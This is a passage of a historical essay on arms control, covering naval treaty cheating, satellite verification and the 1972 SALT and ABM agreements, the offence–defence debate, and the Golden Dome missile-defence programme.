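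Naval officers took part in the murder of another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. At their trial the next year, which newspapers reported at length, they used the London treaty as evidence that politicians were weak and corrupt. The naval staff meanwhile forced out admirals who had supported the treaty. Wakatsuki Reijiro, who had led the delegation in London, defended the treaty in a speech in October 1933 but soon stopped because he believed he was probably marked for assassination.

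In Japan, the London treaty made the next agreement harder to reach, because opponents could blame the treaty for everything they disliked about the government. Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, had argued the opposite to the Senate in 1930, saying that limits produced confidence and confidence produced further limits.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five members. A battleship took more than two years to build, so no country could start and finish one during the notice period, but it could design one. Japan had begun designing the *Yamato*, which would be nearly twice the permitted size, that autumn.

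At a second London conference, Japan asked for the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, was refused, and walked out on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that people took this calmly. British and American leaders expected to win any race that followed, and the Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement". Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty in March without Japan. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lists its aims as limiting naval armament and exchanging information about construction. The treaty capped the size of individual ships but not their number. The older limits on whole fleets lapsed on 31 December 1936.

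### Overweight ships

In 1922 the powers managed without inspectors because anyone could count battleships. The London treaty depended on the weight of much smaller ships, which observers could only guess by looking, but the delegates never discussed verification.

Japan declared its *Mogami*-class light cruisers at 8,500 tons, but Fanning gives their displacement as 9,500 tons as designed, 11,200 at launch, and 12,400 after a refit in 1937–38. They carried fifteen 6-inch guns on mountings that could take 8-inch guns, which Japan installed once the limits had ended. Italy's *Zara*-class heavy cruisers were also well over the 10,000-ton limit. The United States stretched the rules too, listing the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each by leaving out about 3,000 tons under a doubtful reading of the Washington treaty.

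British and American officials suspected Japan of exceeding the limit, but did not know by how much. At a general disarmament conference in Geneva in 1933, their delegations discussed a way of checking compliance, but could not agree on what to do about a country caught cheating. Neither government held Japan accountable for the *Mogami*. Britain instead planned larger light cruisers, with twelve 6-inch guns, to match the ship as Japan had described it.

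Japan gained less from the cheating than one might expect from the tonnage. Its designers were trying to fit too much into each hull, and in March 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized because it was top-heavy. The system broke down because Japan left openly, by the procedure in the treaty, and not because of these breaches.

### What the treaties bought and what they cost

The claim that the treaties restrained the naval arms race for fifteen years is best supported for battleships. From 1922 to 1936 the three largest navies began only two, which Britain had negotiated permission to build at Washington. Britain laid down its next two on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed, which suggests that the treaties had been holding it back. The limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines lasted only six years, and Japan spent the last two preparing to leave the treaties.

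The savings are harder to measure, because some of the money went into cruisers instead. But a cruiser cost much less than a battleship, and in the United States, at least, Congress used the treaty as a reason to hold down the whole naval budget.

Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official and critic of the treaties writing for CSBA, a Washington think tank, argues that the system failed partly because the United States never built the fleet it was allowed, and partly because the ban on new Pacific bases left its navy badly placed to fight there. The first point is mostly a complaint about Congress. In 1934 Congress authorised 102 ships just to bring the navy up to the treaty limits, so for most of the period the limits had not kept the fleet small. Edelman thinks the negotiations encouraged this neglect, and there is some evidence for that. In 1924 many members of Congress put off paying for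 cruisers because they hoped another conference would make them unnecessary, and after the Geneva conference failed, they voted for fifteen. The second point is weakened by the fact that Congress had been unwilling to pay for the bases anyway.

The treaties probably restrained American shipbuilding more than Japanese shipbuilding, but only because Japan had much less industry. In July 1940 Congress passed a single act to enlarge the navy by about 70%, an expansion Japan could not match. Kato Tomosaburo had accepted a limit of 60% of American capital-ship tonnage in 1922 because he expected Japan to end up with less in an open race. That happened after the fleet faction got Japan out of the treaties.

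Edelman also quotes the historian Robert Kaufman's conclusion that arms limits fail unless political relations improve as well. That fits Japan, whose aims in China clashed with the treaties from 1931. It does not explain Geneva, where Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers even though they were friendly. They settled that dispute for good in 1930, and when both began building battleships again in 1937, neither was building against the other.

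## Satellites and the first limits that could be checked, 1955–1972

Nuclear weapons were much easier to hide than battleships, and the Soviet Union closed large parts of its territory to foreigners. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil before it would accept limits, and the Soviet Union called that spying. The two countries first limited their missiles in 1972, when they could count each other's launchers by satellite.

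American officials knew that the Soviet objection had some merit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1951 CIA report, which found that the more thorough the inspections, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Soviet inspectors could learn a great deal about American atomic research, while American inspectors would learn more about the rival country in general, because so little about the Soviet Union was public.

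### Open Skies and the test ban

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, said that inspection had to cover every part of an agreement, but admitted that nobody had found a way to verify that a country had given up all its nuclear weapons.

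Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, gave his answer at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described it as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help the intelligence services and would leave every weapon in place. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant that such photographs would be reassuring in peacetime, but his example also supported Khrushchev's objection, because photographs that warn of an attack can also help to plan one.

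The same quarrel blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect tests in the air or the ocean, but seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the US government thought the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons. The US government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

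In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union suggested three. The next year, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev again offered two or three in December 1962, and by February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, then said the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already told him three would be enough. Dean (1963) reported Kuznetsov's statement to Washington in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*.

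Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. In April the United States and Britain tried to get around the dispute by proposing a fixed number of inspections, reportedly 30 over seven years. That failed too, and on 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections.

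The treaty signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which the United States had insisted on inspectors. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the treaty could increase America's nuclear lead, because the United States was better at testing underground.

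### Corona and the missile gap

From 1956 the United States photographed parts of the Soviet Union from U-2 spy planes, until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Corona, a secret satellite programme run by the CIA and the Air Force, replaced these flights. Each satellite passed over the Soviet Union in an orbit close to the poles and wound its exposed film into a capsule. The capsule fell back through the atmosphere and opened a parachute, and an aircraft trailing hooks caught it near Hawaii.

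After a dozen failures, the Corona satellite programme recovered its first film in August 1960. That film covered about 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together. The early pictures showed objects down to about 12 metres across, enough to find a missile base but not to study a missile. By 1967 the best Corona cameras could photograph objects about two metres across. Cloud could spoil the pictures, and analysts had to wait for the film capsule to come down.

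The photographs soon changed American beliefs about Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election.

| Date of US intelligence estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile force |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Could reach 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
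| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The September estimate followed new Corona flights that summer, which let analysts rule out many suspected bases. Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also supported the lower estimate. Even the new estimate was probably too high, since historians generally put the operational force at about four launchers.

Belief in the missile gap was a mistake of the kind Van Evera calls a blunder, and better information corrected it. The race continued anyway, and the Kennedy administration still decided to build a large force of Minuteman missiles, which eventually reached 1,000. The photographs also revealed how few missiles Khrushchev had, as he had feared. He had boasted about his missiles to hide the shortage, but in October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly made clear that the United States was well ahead.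 Some historians think this exposure helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

### What the 1972 agreements could count

Photographs were good for counting large things that stayed in one place or took a long time to build. A missile silo took months to dig and had roads and fences around it. Missile submarines were built in a few known shipyards. The radars that guided missile defences were as big as buildings. But a photograph could not show how many warheads a missile carried, how many spare missiles were in storage, or what a laboratory was designing.

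In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of missiles, to be checked by inspectors, but the talks failed. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement limited launchers instead of missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to what American satellites could see.

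The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. It also limited the United States to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launch tubes, and the Soviet Union to 62 with 950. Neither country could enlarge a silo by more than 10–15%, a rule meant to keep much bigger missiles out of existing silos.

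The agreement did not limit warheads, although in 1970 the United States had begun to deploy MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile and send each to a separate target. A silo holding three warheads looked the same from above as a silo holding one. Also in 1970, the United States had proposed a MIRV ban with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, and the United States said it could not check compliance with such a ban. The American lead was another obstacle, because the Soviet Union had yet to test MIRVs and did not want to be shut out of the technology. The competition moved to warheads, which the agreement had left out, as it had moved to cruisers after 1922. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled over the 1970s.

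The two agreements had almost identical rules on verification:

- Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", such as satellites, radars and listening posts, used in line with international law.
- Neither would interfere with the other's national technical means, for instance by attacking or blinding a satellite.
- Neither would use "deliberate concealment measures" to obstruct checking. This did not require either to change its existing building and repair practices.
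- A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would discuss complaints and ambiguous activities. It could not rule on them or impose penalties.

The phrase "national technical means" let the two governments rely on spy satellites without naming them. The United States did not officially admit to having any until 1978.

The commission handled some complaints well. The Americans asked about new silos in the Soviet missile fields, and the silos turned out to be for launch control. The Soviets objected to the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos while working on them, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

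### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree not to arm, when an agreement could often give them the same balance of power at less cost. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain it, because a country could let inspectors go anywhere. The obstacle is that those inspectors would also see things that help the other side fight.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country might arm in secret and another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal deters cheating if

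[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of cheating produces the forbidden weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching country detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two countries save by having a deal, which is the most the cheater can lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were punished, and k is the cost of trying.

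Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If each round of cheating has a 10% chance of success, the deal holds as long as the watcher detects at least 39% of failed rounds. If the chance of success is 20%, the watcher has to detect at least 94%. A deal can therefore hold even when monitoring is far from perfect if the weapon takes a long time to build, as a battleship or a missile silo does.

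This sets a minimum for τ. If the watcher can reach that minimum alone, the countries can make a deal without inspectors. If it needs inspectors, τ also has a maximum, above which the watcher learns so much that it would do better to attack or to arm than to keep the deal. When the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection works.

Iraq in the 1990s is one of their examples. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected him, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, so what the inspectors learned could have put him in danger. Britain had a milder version of this problem in 1932, when the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

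The model's prediction that rivals would always make a deal if not for this trade-off is too strong. The 1927 cruiser talks, for example, failed mostly for reasons other than inspection. The model better explains which weapons governments can limit once they want to.

Satellites eased the trade-off because they took photographs with or without a treaty. The Soviet Union lost much of its secrecy in 1960 and could not get it back by refusing to sign. An agreement checked by satellite therefore exposed very little that the Americans could not already see, whereas every inspector would have been a new risk. By 1962 the Soviet Union also had photographic satellites, so it had something to lose if the two sides began attacking them. The rule against concealment required some openness, but only to satellite photography.

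### Missile silos and biology

Satellites alone cannot explain the success of 1972, because Corona had been returning film for almost four years when the freeze talks failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a different explanation in *Dual Use Deception*, arguing that the missiles had become easier to tell apart from civilian rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s its military missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known surface pads.

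Both changes helped, and better cameras made silos easier to tell from pads. But a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind the United States, while in 1972 it had more launchers. Catching up probably did as much as any improvement in monitoring to make a limit acceptable to Soviet leaders.

Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how a country develops and deploys it, and how fast the country could convert civilian versions to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A treaty needs closer inspection when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and inspection is more dangerous when the technology is widely used, because inspectors will see more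 that has nothing to do with the treaty.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a limit | Warships: limits possible if checked from outside |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: limits possible with inspectors | Modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: hardly any limits |

Both variables make limits on missile silos easier to check, because a silo has no civilian use and usually stands far from factories and cities. Biological weapons are harder on both counts. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which may also learn a company's trade secrets or how a country plans to protect its troops.

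The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before the SALT agreements, but it had no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance. This is somewhat weak evidence, since the absence of a treaty would also have fit their theory, but later events do support it. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what was growing in the tanks. Even after the programme came to light, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed routine inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

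## The ABM Treaty of 1972

The ABM Treaty limited interceptors, weapons built only to destroy incoming warheads. American officials had come to think that if they defended their cities, the Soviet Union would build more missiles, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. The Soviet premier dismissed this argument in 1967, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. The treaty stopped the race in missile defences at an early stage, but both countries went on adding warheads.

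### How defence could drive offence

In December 1966 Robert McNamara advised President Lyndon Johnson not to deploy Nike-X, an ABM system the Army had been developing. His draft memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), rests on "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still kill a fifth to a third of the Soviet population. McNamara thought that Soviet leaders wanted the same ability against the United States and would build more missiles to restore it if American interceptors took it away.

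Interceptors looked most threatening when combined with a first strike. A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American strike. McNamara estimated that Soviet retaliation for an American first strike in 1976 would kill 80 million Americans. The heavier version of Nike-X would cut this to 5 million if the Soviet Union did not respond to the system, but only to 70 million if it added 650 mobile missiles. An American president might never consider striking first, but Soviet planners could not count on that, so a purely defensive weapon became part of a security dilemma.

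The argument also depended on cost. McNamara (1961) put the initial investment in one more Minuteman, the standard American land-based missile, at about $4 million. His department later estimated that Galosh, the interceptor the Soviet Union was installing around Moscow, cost at least $15 million per missile, including its share of the radars. If one interceptor stops one warhead, the defender spends at least $15 million to stop a $4 million missile, or at least $3.75 for every dollar the attacker spends.

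Suppose the attacker puts three warheads on each missile, raising its price to $6 million (an invented figure). The defender then needs three interceptors per missile, which cost $45 million, or $7.50 for every dollar the attacker spends.

Nike-X interceptors would have been much cheaper, because so many shared the same radars. The heavier version of the system would have had 8,500 interceptors for $17.6 billion, or about $2.1 million each.

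| Defender's spending for each dollar of offence | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Galosh, one interceptor per warhead | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| Nike-X, one interceptor per warhead | $0.52 | $1.04 |
| Nike-X, two interceptors per warhead | $1.04 | $2.07 |
| Nike-X, two per warhead, at twice the estimated cost | $2.07 | $4.14 |

So offence was not always cheaper than defence. A reliable Nike-X interceptor would have cost about half as much as the single-warhead missile it stopped. But by late 1966 Sprint, Nike-X's short-range interceptor, had fully succeeded in one of six test flights, and McNamara expected the whole system to cost 50 to 100% more than the estimate. Sprint could also protect only an area about 25 miles in radius. Interceptors near Boston could not defend Chicago, while an attacker could aim every extra warhead at the city with the weakest defence.

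McNamara's own comparison similarly depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack. If the number was 22 million, one dollar of new mobile missiles would offset four dollars of American defence. If it was 66 million, they would have to spend $1.67 for each dollar the United States spent on defence. Putting several warheads on missiles they already had would cost them far less.

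### Kosygin's objection

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, found this way of thinking repellent. According to notes in the Department of State's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he asked British ministers in London that February what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if both sides gave up defences, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons.

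Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967, and McNamara argued for limits in person over lunch on the first day. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, written by Read for the State Department, records the exchanges. Kosygin complained of a "commercial approach" and said that offensive weapons, not ABMs, were the cause of the problem. He would agree with McNamara only if the talks covered both. Johnson and McNamara replied that they intended to cover both, and Johnson asked repeatedly for a time and place to begin. Kosygin would not give one while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

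Kosygin had already told the British that he "fully understood" how defences prompted the other side to build new offensive weapons. He also said that ABMs were very costly and that he did not want to develop them. People often describe what followed as a Soviet education in nuclear strategy, but Kosygin seems to have understood the argument already and mainly lacked a reason to act on it.

The Soviet Union soon had a reason to negotiate, because its missile force had grown enough that a freeze would no longer leave it far behind. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), a reprinted news report from 1968, says the force had more than doubled in a year to over 700 missiles, and argues that Soviet generals would never have approved talks without this new strength. The two governments agreed to talks in the summer of 1968. Johnson called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August,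 and the talks began under President Richard Nixon in November 1969.

By then the Soviet Union also had more to fear from American technology. It had stopped building its ABM system around Moscow at 64 launchers, while the United States was developing faster interceptors and much better radars. In 1970 Soviet negotiators offered a treaty on ABMs alone, the opposite of what Kosygin had asked for at Glassboro. Nixon insisted on limiting offensive weapons too.

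### Sentinel and Safeguard

The American government reached the treaty by an equally indirect route. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave in San Francisco that September, McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He also explained why a defence against the Soviet Union would fail, then announced that the United States would build an ABM system anyway.

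The new system, called Sentinel, would cost about $5 billion and protect the country against China, which had tested a nuclear-armed missile but had none that could reach America. In a later draft of *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X*, McNamara had conceded that a limited system might be worth its cost, since it could prevent every American death from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles. Johnson was also under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and from Congress, which had voted money for Nike-X that he had not requested. He feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back while the Soviet Union built its own system.

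The Army planned to put Sentinel's interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads, near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other large cities. Residents objected to having them nearby, though they might have accepted a missile defence in North Dakota. In January 1969 more than a thousand people, most of them hostile, attended an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts, and physicists from the Argonne laboratory near Chicago helped organise opposition there. Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, halted construction within weeks. In March Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would begin by defending missile silos in thinly populated states.

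The move addressed the neighbours' objections, but scientists still opposed the system. In 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons, had explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could use cheap decoys, or blind the radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Several former presidential science advisers testified against Safeguard in the Senate in the spring of 1969. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter testified in favour and accused some opponents of miscalculating how many Minutemen would survive a Soviet attack. A professional society of operations researchers later agreed with much of his criticism.

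On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over an amendment to cut off funding for Nixon's Safeguard system. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment, which would have failed on a tie anyway. Safeguard survived, but Congress was unlikely to pay for all twelve sites.

### What the treaty limited

Both countries accepted that they would keep some defences, but not enough to protect a whole nation. The main terms of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) were these:

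- **Sites:** Each country could have two, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each within a circle of 150 km radius. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors.
- **Radars:** The capital site could have up to six small radar complexes. The silo site could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. Each country could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward.
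- **Testing:** Neither country could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each could have up to 15 launchers at its test ranges.
- **Other weapons:** Neither could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them for that purpose.
- **Duration:** The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

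The rules on radars were meant to prevent a breakout. A country could produce interceptors fairly quickly, but a large radar took years to build and was easy to see by satellite. Without radars in the right places, a stockpile of interceptors would be little use.

The two sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart. The Department of State (1972) told Nixon that the United States could keep the site it was building at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to abandon a second in Montana. In 1974 a protocol limited each country to one site, and the Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States finished the Grand Forks site in 1975. The day after it became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army began shutting it down a few months later.

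The accompanying Interim Agreement, the five-year freeze on launchers, had gaps. Each country could add some submarine missiles if it scrapped the same number of older launchers. The agreement did not cover mobile land-based missiles, and it explicitly allowed modernisation. The State Department pointed out that the United States could keep converting silos for Minuteman III and submarines for Poseidon, the two missiles that carried MIRVs.

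### The race that continued

The United States had planned its MIRVs largely to get through Soviet defences. In 1966 American intelligence was watching the Soviet Union build a second defensive system, known as Tallinn, but could not agree on whether it was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union would have some kind of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s, and his projections for 1976 included 5,000 Soviet interceptors. In *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, he asked for $3.2 billion over five years for Poseidon. A full Soviet defence would have cost an estimated $20–25 billion, much more than the American response.

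The Soviet Tallinn system turned out to be an anti-aircraft system. The 1972 treaty removed any prospect of a nationwide Soviet missile defence, but the United States still went ahead with MIRVs. It eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs and about ten on each of the 496 Poseidons in 31 submarines, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on launchers that had previously held about a thousand missiles. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and put them on larger missiles, some of which could carry ten.

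| | Before the treaty | Early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| American interceptors | up to 8,500 considered | none |
| Soviet ABM launchers | 64 | 64 or fewer |
| American land-based missile launchers | 1,054 (1972) | about 1,050 |
| Soviet land-based missile launchers | about 1,618 (1972) | about 1,400 |
| American missile warheads | 1,566 (1967) | about 7,000 |
| Soviet missile warheads | about 600 (1967) | more than 6,000 |

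In 1966, before the two governments began discussing limits, McNamara's department projected 6,931 American missile warheads for 1976. The treaty barely changed that plan. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting ABMs "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", as the National Security Archive records. He may have been right, but by then both governments had other incentives to continue. MIRVs were a cheap way to cover more targets, including the other side's silos, and neither government wanted to give them up while the other might have them.

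### Why the two governments signed

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that the treaty originated with a small community of American scientists and strategists, who developed the case against missile defence around 1960, took it into government, and then passed it to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), traced the Soviet side of this history through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately. At a 1964 conference in India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that ABMs would speed up the arms race, and the Soviet scientists mostly disagreed. Over the next few years some of them came to agree, and they had access to Soviet leaders that ordinary critics lacked.

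This explains why a ban on defensive weapons was thinkable, but it explains the timing less well, because Kosygin could already state the argument in February 1967. It also doesn't easily explain why the MIRV programme went ahead, since many of the same scientists opposed it and in 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to stop deploying new strategic weapons. Unlike the missile defences the scientists had helped to stop, which were expensive and doubtful, MIRVs were cheap and worked.

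That suggests a simpler explanation, that neither country gave up much, but this is incomplete. Time's *The ABM* reported that Soviet defence spending roughly matched American spending outside Vietnam, from an economy half the size, and gave this as one reason Moscow was willing to bargain. Galosh was slow, its radars could track few targets, and a large attack would have overwhelmed it. But governments can postpone a poor system without a treaty, and poor technology cannot explain why the two countries promised indefinitely not to test space-based defences, which nobody could yet build. Some in Washington were also optimistic about the technology. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected the American lead in electronics and computing to produce a system the Soviet Union could not match.

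*The Purposes of Arms Control*, by John D. Maurer (not the historian of the naval treaties), centers its explanation on those two men. By the autumn of 1969 they had concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites, so they wanted a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted low limits because they considered ABMs dangerous in anyone's hands. Both groups could therefore support the same proposal. The United States made it in April 1970, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted it in principle.

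Laird and Packard soon regretted this. In 1970 the Senate seemed ready to fund more sites as long as they defended silos, and the next year the Defense Department demanded four American sites for one Soviet site. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equality. The Defense Department did get a treaty allowing research short of testing, and an explicit right to withdraw, which the Soviet delegates had thought unnecessary. Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet deployment until American technology and Congress were ready.

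Of these accounts, Maurer's best explains why the United States proposed what it did. But the explanation relies on opposition in Congress, which scientists had done much to create, so it is incomplete without part of Adler's account. Maurer says little about why the Soviet Union agreed, and acknowledges that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited.

Critics of the whole offence–defence argument point to the growth of Soviet warheads after the United States closed its only ABM site, which is strong evidence for their view. Wohlstetter wrote in 1974 that there had been no spiral to stop. American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s, after inflation, and American officials had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Trachtenberg and colleagues found no evidence that American restraint had ever led to Soviet restraint, and Franklin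 Miller, a former official they interviewed, called the idea "absurd".

However, it is evidence against Kissinger's promise more than against McNamara's warning. McNamara argued that building defences would lead the other side to add warheads, which does not imply that giving up defences would lead anyone to remove warheads. The critics also explain the American MIRV programme poorly. McNamara's memorandum describes it as a hedge against a Soviet ABM system and MIRVs on large Soviet missiles, so it was a reaction to what the other side might do, even if half of the threat never appeared. Once the programme existed, it could continue without its original justification.

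### Krasnoyarsk and the American withdrawal

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, but this one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Few American officials believed this. Some feared the radar was the start of a nationwide defence, though its builders had probably wanted to avoid the expense of a site in the far north.

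In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down. The rule had worked roughly as intended, since the United States found the radar years before it could have operated. But the admission took six years and a new Soviet leadership. The treaty meanwhile survived a long dispute over President Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence in space.

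The United States withdrew from the treaty after the rivalry that produced it had ended. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by Laird and Packard's withdrawal clause, saying that the United States needed to defend itself against terrorists and states such as North Korea. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force and would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles.

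For some years the offence–defence argument looked wrong. The United States installed only 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at one site, and both countries kept reducing their warheads. Then in 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. By 2024 it had more than 600 warheads in all and had built three large fields of missile silos. Chinese officials complain about American missile defences, but China was also becoming richer and more worried about a war over Taiwan, and would probably have enlarged its small force anyway.

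### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The first article of the ABM Treaty had banned this kind of system. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is also meant to include interceptors in orbit, which the treaty had barred the United States from even testing. Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that these weapons do not yet exist.

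The first stage is much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would focus on attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes against American leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage will mostly connect existing systems and should be complete by 2028, and newer technology should follow by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

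Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that would do everything in Trump's order. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the programme has committed all of it. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon had asked for another $17.5 billion, almost all of it through a special budget bill that may never pass. A Senate committee instead proposed about $9.8 billion in ordinary funding and asked for an independent cost estimate.

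In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. They note that even a limited strike by either country could involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, plus decoys. If they are right, Russia and China have little need to respond. But missiles take years to build, and both governments must decide now what they will need against a system planned for 2035, whose design the Pentagon has kept largely secret. American planners were in much the same position in 1966, when they ordered thousands of warheads partly to get past a Soviet defence that was never built.

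## Gorbachev's change of mind about the West, 1985–1991

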